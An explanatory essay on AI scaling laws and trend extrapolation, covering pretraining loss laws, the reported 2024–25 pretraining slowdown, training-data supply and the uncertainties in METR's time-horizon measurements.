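# Will new scaling laws follow pretraining, and how far can AI trend lines be extrapolated?

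## Scaling laws, trend lines and the two-year question

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from an input such as computing power ("compute"), data or model size. It should hold over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of that input. A trend line is a fit of performance against time, usually with performance on a logarithmic scale. Forecasters commonly extend trend lines to estimate when AI will reach a given level.

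For years it hardly mattered whether a forecaster meant a scaling law or a trend line. Developers spent more every year, the extra spending lowered their models' error at a predictable rate, and charts of progress over time were roughly straight. Since late 2024 much of the gain has come from newer ways of using compute, so extending the old line for another two years now involves guessing which of them will keep producing gains.

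### Three places to spend compute

Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of building a large language model. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the network, to make the right tokens more probable. Researchers score the model by its loss, which is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A loss of 1.95, in the usual natural-logarithm units, means that the model typically gives the right token about a one-in-seven chance.

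In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, often ones with a checkable result such as a maths problem or code that must run, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Generating the attempts can take much of the compute. DeepMind's Go-playing systems were an early and extreme case. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI, notes that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used most of their training compute to simulate games. It excludes both from its trend for training compute because the two alone would distort it.

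Inference scaling means using more compute when someone runs a model. The model can reason longer before it answers, or produce many answers from which a checker picks one. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* describe experiments with the second method in which the chance that at least one of k attempts was correct rose in line with the logarithm of k. Going from 10 attempts to 100 raised that chance about as much as going from 1 to 10.

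### Why exponential growth looks straight

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios rather than the equal differences of an ordinary axis, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year therefore rises by the same distance each year. If y = y₀·gᵗ, then log y = log y₀ + t·log g, which is a straight line in t with slope log g.

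Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models (the most capable of their time) at a factor of 5 per year. This is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude per year, or a doubling time of 5.2 months.

Logarithmic axes also make errors look small. Growth of 5 times a year gives a factor of 25 after two years, and growth of 4 times a year gives 16. The second result is more than a third lower, but on a chart that spans ten orders of magnitude, the two points are separated by only about 2% of the chart's height.

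### The basic law

The simplest scaling law for pretraining relates the loss L to the training compute C:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited compute because even a perfect predictor could not know every next word. The second term is the reducible loss. A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

If a = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next factor of ten removes 11% of what is left, so a hundredfold increase removes about 21%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute. So even when the law holds exactly, each further improvement of the same size takes more compute than the last, and steady progress over time requires inputs that grow exponentially.

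The figure of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), who trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss plotted against compute formed a straight line on log-log axes across eight orders of magnitude of compute. Their formula had no floor (in effect E = 0), though they noted that the loss must level off before reaching zero. Later that year, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) added the constant in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* and named the two parts of the loss "reducible" and "irreducible". They could estimate the floor for images and video but not for language, even with data from the largest models of the day.

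Then came a correction about how to spend the money. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a law with separate terms for parameters N and training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times for a tenfold increase in compute. Chinchilla, trained to test this with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute budget. The result became a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, this ratio only minimises training loss for a fixed training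 budget. Developers now often deliberately use far more tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run.

The constants in these laws are less certain than their reported precision implies. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that one of the three reported fits described them badly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. The paper's own fit has a loss floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data. If developers split compute optimally between parameters and data, the exponents combine as αβ/(α+β) into a compute exponent of about 0.18. Ten times the compute would then cut the loss above that floor by 34%.

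The 11% reduction applies to the whole loss, while the 34% applies only to the part above the floor. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the refitted formula gives a total loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute lowers the total to 1.92. Applying the floorless exponent of 0.05 from the same starting point gives 1.76, which is below the estimated floor. The two teams used different text, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on a term that could not be estimated precisely from the early data.

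*(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law research by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), traces disagreements between published laws to the choice of equation, training set-up and optimisation method. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) places the straight stretch of a scaling curve between a plateau, where the model has too little data to beat a best guess, and the floor. An exponent therefore describes only one family of models, over the range in which it was measured.

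### From a law to a line over time

None of the formulas so far contains a date. Time enters only because the inputs grow.

Besides compute itself, the other input is algorithmic progress, which means reaching the same capability with less computation through better methods or better data. Multiply the compute by this gain in efficiency and the product is the effective compute. If performance is a power of effective compute with exponent s, taking logarithms and looking at the change per year gives:

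growth of performance = s × (growth of compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

with every growth rate in orders of magnitude a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive this relation for the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. They estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year. Together with compute growth of 5 times a year, that makes effective compute grow 17.5 times a year, or 1.24 orders of magnitude.

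If s is 0.4, a round number that roughly matches the time horizon's doubling every seven months between 2019 and 2025, simple arithmetic gives the consequences over two years.

| What happens | Growth of horizon per year | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and exponent stay as they are | 3.1× | 10× |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms keep their pace | 2.3× | 5× |
| Compute growth and algorithmic progress both halve | 1.8× | 3× |
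| Inputs keep their pace, the exponent halves | 1.8× | 3× |

("Halves" refers to orders of magnitude, so compute grows by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 5.) When growth in both inputs slows, the performance trend bends even though the scaling law still holds. A weaker scaling law would produce the same bend, so telling the two apart requires data on the inputs, not just a chart of performance over time.

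Whitfill and colleagues think it likely that compute and algorithmic progress would slow together, because finding better algorithms takes experiments and experiments take compute. In their model, halving the growth of research compute eventually halves the growth of the time horizon. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable, because it rules out a future in which AI systems do the research and speed up algorithmic progress without a matching increase in hardware. To check that s is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same and mainly the compute varies. The relation was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. They do not regard the test as decisive because it covers only two families.

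Since 2010, the training compute of AI models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year. Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to higher spending and some to better hardware. In a separate breakdown for the largest models, it attributes about 40% of the growth to using more chips. Developers have also lengthened training runs by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, but this cannot continue for long. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense, and that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027, give or take two years. Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to a factor of 3.6, unless developers made up the difference with more chips. The trend line over time would then be flatter, even though the loss formula would be as accurate as before.

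Conversely, a trend line can stay straight while the sources of progress behind it change. Suppose pretraining adds 0.5 orders of magnitude a year to some measure of performance, and then slows to 0.2. If RL and inference scaling arrive in time to add the missing 0.3, the change won't be visible in the chart. Something like this may have happened after 2024, when the gains from pretraining appear to have slowed. A forecaster who took the straight line as evidence of a single durable process would have predicted performance correctly so far but misunderstood its cause. The mistake would become apparent only when the newer sources also slowed, and another source might or might not replace them.

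### Why two years

Two years is a long time to extrapolate from the available data. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has a time-horizon series that starts with models from 2019, but reasoning models, which are trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering, have shaped only about the last two years of it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports a rise of 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, measured on its Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. Projecting another 28 points by late 2028 would extend that trend by about its own length. The benchmarks may also stop being useful in that time, since leading ones often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND.

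It is also a short time for anyone who has to act. Sarma and colleagues point out that some credible forecasters, including heads of leading laboratories, expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years, and that much institutional preparation would come too late if these forecasters are right. They advise treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for rather than debating exact probabilities. But they think some of the inputs to forecasts, including compute trends and scaling laws, have real predictive value for near-term decisions.

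There is a modest but fairly good case for extrapolating AI trend lines, and even writers who distrust long-range AI forecasts accept it. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, says that a line that has been steady for many years will often continue for another year or two. The record since 2019 is just about long enough to meet that condition, but the record since late 2024 is too short.

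Long-running trends can also mislead. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) retells a parable about aircraft. By the mid-1960s, airliners had been getting faster and larger for many years. Boeing's main project was a supersonic airliner, and some people thought commercial space travel was close. But the 747, which Boeing regarded as the lesser project, turned out to be more important, and airliners today fly no faster than it did.

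Even a correct extrapolation may not answer the question we care about. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity is easy to project, but nobody could have worked out in advance which perplexity corresponds to which standard of chess. *Cold Takes*, Holden Karnofsky's blog, draws a similar contrast. One can forecast when world population will reach 10 billion by extending the existing trend, but the world does not visibly approach transformative AI from year to year.

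A small change in one measure can also accompany a large change in another. When Henighan and colleagues retrained image models to classify pictures, larger models continued to do better, following a separate power law, even though their original loss had nearly reached its floor. The time horizon is easier to interpret than the loss because it is measured in human working time. But it still describes a particular set of software tasks at a particular success rate, and a tenfold rise by 2028 would not settle whether a company could give an AI a month-long project and expect it to finish.

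## Establishing what has slowed in pretraining

People who say that pretraining scaling has slowed may mean that the scaling law for loss has failed, that the law holds but users notice less improvement from each tenfold increase in compute, that developers have stopped raising pretraining compute, or that usable text is running short. Each of these claims would need different evidence.

| What may have happened | What would show it |
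|---|---|
| The loss law failed | Large runs end with a higher loss than a fit to smaller runs predicts |
| Users notice less | Loss follows the curve, but benchmark scores and user preferences rise less per tenfold increase |
| Developers stopped raising pretraining compute | Successive leading models use similar amounts of it |
| Usable text is running short | Developers repeat or generate text, and loss falls less than it would with fresh text |

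Pretraining can slow in several ways at once. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a developer who runs out of fresh text can reduce loss only by adding parameters, so loss falls more slowly as compute grows even though the law remains accurate.

### The reports of late 2024

The idea of a slowdown spread in November 2024, when employees of three companies spoke to the press anonymously. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary of the coverage, reports that a large OpenAI model code-named Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training. But the finished model improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. It was not consistently better at programming, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes a Bloomberg report that a coming version of Google's Gemini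 had fallen short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late.

Company heads disagreed about whether progress was slowing. Sam Altman of OpenAI said "there is no wall", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic saw no sign of levelling off, though he added that progress could stop at any time. Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* reports that Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that May, told Reuters that the age of scaling was over.

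The Orion story is weak evidence about the loss law. It describes what staff had hoped for and compares two steps of unequal size. GPT-4 used roughly 100 times the pretraining compute of GPT-3, while Orion used about 10 times that of GPT-4. With the compute exponent of 0.18 from the refitted Chinchilla law, a hundredfold increase cuts the reducible loss by 56% and a tenfold increase cuts it by 34%. Staff should therefore have expected a smaller improvement from Orion even if the law held exactly.

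OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that the company had meant it to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the expected improvement across the board. The lower number does fit the compute used to train the model. OpenAI staff explained in a talk about the training run, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, that each whole GPT number conventionally stands for a hundredfold increase in compute.

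### GPT-4.5 and the predicted curve

On the day OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in an interview that the model's performance matched what the company had projected from all its earlier models (Kantrowitz, 2025, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*). Asked whether returns were tailing off, he answered, "No, we are seeing the same returns." Chen had an obvious interest in giving that answer, and outsiders have no loss curve to check it against.

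In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used benchmarks to check whether pretraining has slowed. The post fits benchmark scores against pretraining compute for the eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them over eight months in 2024, and its training methods probably changed little in that time, so most of the difference between the models comes from compute. tmychow extended the fit to GPT-4.5's estimated compute and found that GPT-4.5 scored on or above the line.

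This is decent evidence against a collapse in returns, but it doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of post-training (the stages after pretraining, including RL). GPT-4.5 also had newer post-training, which could hide a shortfall in pretraining, and a commenter under the post objected that nobody outside OpenAI can test the underlying base model. Still, no public evidence on Orion or GPT-4.5 shows a large run finishing with a higher loss than predicted.

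### What users noticed

GPT-4.5 still disappointed many users. Lockwood lists its price at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, against $5 and $15 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous general model. Chen put the preference for GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o at about 60% for everyday use and almost 70% for professional work. If those are shares of head-to-head comparisons, users preferred GPT-4o in about 40% of everyday comparisons, at a tenth of the price or less. OpenAI's launch video also showed GPT-4.5 doing worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that tmychow describes as 50 times cheaper. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he thinks OpenAI found its new model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic and considered this a disaster.

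GPT-4.5 disappointed partly because most users compared it with the new reasoning models and with recent smaller models, rather than with the original GPT-4 of 2023. By mid-2024, better data and post-training had let developers match or beat GPT-4 with models four to eight times smaller. In December 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark accepted that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. But he called the claim that scaling had stalled false in the larger sense, because reasoning techniques had opened another way to scale (quoted in Willison, 2024).

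Sara Hooker, who formerly led a research lab at the AI company Cohere and now runs Adaption Labs, draws a harsher conclusion. She told The Indian Express in February 2026 that "just making the model bigger is done" (*Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans*). Her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* points to small models that beat much larger ones: Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B, where B means billion parameters.

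Hooker's examples show that size is a poor guide to quality across generations of models, but not that extra size has stopped helping within a generation, since the newer models also had better training methods and data. When the interviewer raised Amodei's view that pretraining still brings gains, Hooker replied that she doubted anyone would make their model four times larger in the next year, "even if you're still seeing some gains". That is a forecast of what developers will spend, and it could be right even if the scaling law still holds.

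Her argument about what the laws predict is stronger. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) summarises her case that they are reliable for pretraining loss but unreliable for performance on actual tasks. xAI's Grok 4 may be an example. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some suspect that Grok 4 lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of scale either.

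### Why developers held back

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the scaling-up of pretraining compute had "stalled out". His claim is about inputs, and he has also accepted that the scaling laws themselves may well hold.

The estimates for 2023 to 2025 support him. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, the first such reversal in the GPT series. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of less than 1.6 times a year. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year over the same period, but the resulting models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly the best. These figures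 cover only the final training run. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI attributes the reversal to post-training giving better returns on compute than pretraining. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Tripling post-training therefore raised the total by only 2%, whereas tripling pretraining nearly tripled it. Epoch AI judges that, with the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pretraining, which would make post-training about 100 times as effective per unit of extra compute. It roughly estimates, from limited data, that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

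Chips were also scarce. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation) at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations), about 50 times GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵, would have occupied about half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments, and Epoch AI found that experiments took most of the company's compute in 2024.

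Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, thinks the pause is temporary. Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* reports that he expected reasoning to define 2025 while pretraining hit diminishing returns. He later wrote that pretraining "isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". Log-linear returns mean that each further gain of the same size takes ten times the compute. Pretraining has always had roughly log-linear returns, and McGrew expects RL's returns to fall to the same level once developers have used up the easy gains. Money should then flow back to pretraining. OpenAI gave another reason to invest in pretraining when it launched GPT-4.5, describing more knowledgeable pretrained models as a stronger foundation for reasoning.

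McGrew's argument depends on pretraining still offering its old returns when developers come back to it, which it won't if they have run short of fresh text by then. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that post-training could keep growing rapidly for not much more than a year. Pretraining should therefore be growing again by about now, which allows a partial test of the argument.

Vladimir Nesov, a writer on compute trends, argues that compute growth never stopped. In *Slowdown After 2028* he calculates that the raw compute of a frontier training system is growing about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55 times a year. He estimates that the data centre in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, will have enough chips in 2026 to pretrain a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In his account, released models seemed to stop improving because data centres take years to build and training comes afterwards.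 He thinks Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, were the first to combine up-to-date RL with substantially more pretraining than GPT-4, perhaps 8 to 15 times as much.

Nesov and Ord are mostly describing different quantities. Ord is right about the models available up to the middle of 2025, and Nesov may be right about the hardware. But a company that can do a very large pretraining run may decide to use the chips for RL or to serve customers instead. You did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

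### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, with figures updated to 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the supply. It puts the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, at about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of this is good enough to train on, but repeating that usable text can stretch it by a factor of three to five. Taking 20% and a factor of four gives 510 trillion × 0.2 × 4, or about 400 trillion tokens of effective supply.

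Training runs in 2024 used up to about 15 trillion tokens, and datasets had been growing 2.4 times a year. At that rate, a run would need all 400 trillion tokens in a little under four years. Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate is 2028, with most of the probability between 2026 and 2032. If a model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, then a run on D tokens needs C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D² FLOP. For 400 trillion tokens, this is about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, over 2,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

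Developers who train on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, a practice called overtraining, will reach the data limit sooner. Llama 3 8B, one of Hooker's examples, was trained at close to 100 times the compute-optimal ratio. Villalobos and colleagues consider five times that ratio reasonable for frontier models, which brings the limit forward by a year.

The factor for repetition deserves more scrutiny than the size of the web. It comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained models of up to 9 billion parameters and found that four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text. They fitted a formula for effective data, where U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of extra passes:

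D_eff = U·[1 + R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

Lecture slides by Lyu give the fitted constant R\* as about 15.4. With that value, four passes over the text (R = 3) are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, and ten passes to one over 7.8 times as much. Further passes cannot raise this above 16.4 times.

Two less encouraging studies from 2026 found that repeating data beyond some point makes the loss rise. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues trained hundreds of models of up to about 1 billion parameters for *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), and *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports the same effect. The simplest version of Lovelace and colleagues' law counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh, then adds an overfitting penalty, P·R·N/U, which grows with the number of extra passes and with the size of the model relative to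 its unique text. In one test with 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, they used the fullest version of their law to choose a model of 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. It reached a perplexity of 17.7, against 19.3 for the model of 950 million parameters and seven passes chosen using Muennighoff and colleagues' law. Strong weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, cut the penalty by about 70%, so better methods can reduce the harm from repetition.

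Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept the older formula but let R\* vary, and found that R\* falls as models grow. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted constants imply an R\* of about 4 for a model of 600 million parameters, the largest they trained, and about 2 at 3 billion. At 100 billion the formula gives about 0.5, so repeating the text without limit would add only as much as new text half its length. They found paraphrasing the text with another model even less useful for large models.

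If that last figure were right, the factor of four in the supply estimate would drop to about 1.5. The effective supply would be about 150 trillion tokens, the compute limit would be about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the text would run out about a year earlier. But 100 billion parameters is more than 160 times the size of any model in the fit, and it is unclear whether repetition becomes more or less useful at scale. Qin and colleagues found that repetition helps less when there is more text per parameter, whereas Yan et al. (2026), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, conclude that larger datasets tolerate more passes, based on a mathematical analysis of linear regression with some tests on language models.

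Nesov expected no trouble with data until after 2026, partly because companies had years of warning. But in the talk that Lockwood quotes, an OpenAI employee said that compute had been the main constraint up to GPT-4, and that from GPT-4.5 onwards the company was "much more data bound" in some respects. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, OpenAI also tried generated text for Orion and found that it made the model too similar to earlier ones. Villalobos and colleagues still think developers will probably get round the limit by using synthetic data, other kinds of data and methods that learn more from each token. They think synthetic data is most promising where a program can check the output, as in mathematics and programming.

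### The newest models

No published compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026 show whether pretraining has started growing again. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but without a compute figure nobody outside the company can check the prediction. Even a total compute figure would not test McGrew's argument, because OpenAI could have reached it by expanding RL while keeping pretraining the same.

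Outsiders can estimate a model's size from its price and how fast it produces tokens, as Epoch AI has done for earlier models, but they can't learn much this way about how many tokens the developer trained it on. Synthetic data makes training compute even harder to estimate, because when a large model writes the training text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute belongs in the total. Nesov's guess that the models of late 2025 used 8 to 15 times GPT-4's compute is inferred from the hardware that existed at the time.

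### What a forecaster may conclude

A failure of the loss law would affect a forecast most, because no earlier fit would apply to larger models. It is also the possibility with the least evidence, so forecasters can give it a small probability until someone publishes a large run that missed its predicted loss.

At Nesov's rate of 3.55 times a year, compute grows about 12.6-fold in two years, only slightly more than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If the scaling law holds but users notice its effects less, pretraining alone would add one more improvement like the one that disappointed users in 2025, and most of the gain by late 2028 would have to come from elsewhere. A forecaster who takes this view should extrapolate results on real tasks rather than loss.

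The best-supported account of 2023 to 2025 is that developers chose to pause the scaling of pretraining. This gives some reason for optimism, because the leading models improved quickly while their training compute grew by less than 1.6 times a year. If developers now return to 3.55 times a year without taking chips from RL, pretraining will add to a trend to which it had been contributing little. But if the models of late 2025 were already part of that return, the recent slope includes some of this gain, and forecasters who add the full gain to it will count that part twice.

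A shortage of text would matter mainly near the end of a two-year forecast made in late 2026, because the median date for the shortage is 2028. Heavy overtraining or poor returns from repeating text could each bring that date forward by about a year. This is a reason to widen the range of a forecast for late 2028 downward, and to change one for 2027 much less.

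## Fitting a short trend and its error band

To fit a trend to results on real tasks, a forecaster has to choose what to measure and which years to include. Either choice can change a two-year AI forecast severalfold. METR's time horizon is a natural measure to start with.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's test suite has about 230 tasks in roughly 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a skilled person a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A model usually attempts each task eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to the chance p of success on a task that takes a person time t:

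p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other parameter, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p = 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h·(1/4)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest measured horizon in March 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. On such a shallow curve, doubling the length of a task at the 50% horizon lowers the chance of success only to 40%. A small change in the success rate on long tasks therefore changes the estimated horizon a lot.

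METR estimates the error bars by bootstrapping. It randomly resamples the task families, the tasks within them and the attempts many times, refits the curve each time and reports the spread. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimated time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Earlier models had error bars of about a factor of two in each direction. A lead researcher on the original time-horizon paper, writing for METR, says they have no idea whether Opus 4.5's true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

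### Errors that tilt the line

If an error multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor, it would shift the trend line without changing its slope. But most known problems affect the newest models most.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program contained a mistaken penalty on large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. This lowered the estimated horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, so growth looked faster than it was. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

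Careless failures also distort the logistic fit. Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few minutes, and these failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon of a model near the end of the suite. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. METR also tried a version with a single slope, β, for all models. This version predicted results on left-out task families better than any other version tested, and it puts Opus 4.6's horizon at roughly 8 hours 20 minutes.

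The human completion times are another source of error. METR uses times from people who completed the task where it can, and a researcher's estimate where it can't. It calculates that 80% of individual completion times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose times came out too high, which inflates the horizons of models that can do them.

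| Change to the method | Effect on the newest models' 50% horizons | Effect on earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the mistaken penalty | Down by up to 20% | Smaller |
| Use a different success curve | Down by up to 35% | Generally smaller |
| Use private tasks only | Opus 4.6 down 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes | Mostly within 5–10% |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | Down 10–15% | Smaller |
| Adjust for noise in human times | Opus 4.6 down by about 25–40% | Little change before Opus 4.5 |

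The reductions overlap, so they can't be added. With the usual curve, adjusting for noise and using only private tasks together lower the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the headline figure. METR stresses that the noise adjustment is very uncertain. The private-task result may also cast less doubt on the headline figure than it seems to, because most of the difference comes from five public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Still, the result shows that a few tasks can change the estimate substantially.

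The blog post *How to game the METR plot* complains that only 14 tasks in the original, smaller suite lasted between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 had their horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours. The post adds that most tasks in the one-to-four-hour range involve cybersecurity or machine learning, areas where developers are already trying to improve their models. If so, the measured horizon could rise faster than general ability without anyone intending to game the test.

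The post's other objection, that the logistic curve almost guarantees an exponential trend, is weaker. A METR employee replied that quite different curves produce the same trend, and another commenter got a similar one by estimating success separately at each task length. The employee attributes the trend to the tasks being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length while models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate, which makes the time horizon grow exponentially. Another commenter lists raw scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. The nine-point rise from o3 to Opus 4.5 corresponds to about a threefold increase in the time horizon.

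### A measure without hours

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also uses a logistic curve, but its curve relates a model's score on a benchmark to the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, without using human times. Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and a steepness for each benchmark from a large table of scores. Because many models share some of their benchmarks, the index can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing the index values of two reference models.

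The index grows linearly, by about 14 points a year, while the horizon grows exponentially. Both could still be tracking the same progress, for the reason the METR employee gave. A few mistimed tasks affect the index less than the horizon, but a benchmark on which most models score close to 0% or 100% barely distinguishes between them, and training aimed at popular benchmarks can raise the index without a matching gain elsewhere. No one knows how much work a 14-point gain represents, either. It makes sense to fit both measures and be suspicious if only one of them accelerates.

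For now, the index can also still register improvement. In May 2026, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. The usable METR series therefore stops at about Opus 4.6.

### Which years to fit

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives doubling times for three periods. A quantity that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(730/d) over two years. If we start from a time horizon of 12 hours and count 167 hours as a working month, as METR does, the three doubling times give very different forecasts.

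| Models fitted | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 13× | About 1 working month |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 48× | About 3.4 working months |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 302× | About 22 working months |

The fastest forecast is 23 times the slowest. The three rows aren't independent estimates, because they all include the models released since 2024.

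The best argument for the short window is that the process behind the trend has changed. Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and what developers did with GPT-2 may be a poor guide to future progress from RL. If the true growth rate did rise in 2024, a fit that starts in 2019 averages it with a slower rate that no longer applies.

People usually choose the short window after looking at the chart. A fit that starts where the trend appears to steepen will be steep, even if the steepening was partly luck. The faster growth may also be temporary, because it coincided with the rapid expansion of post-training.

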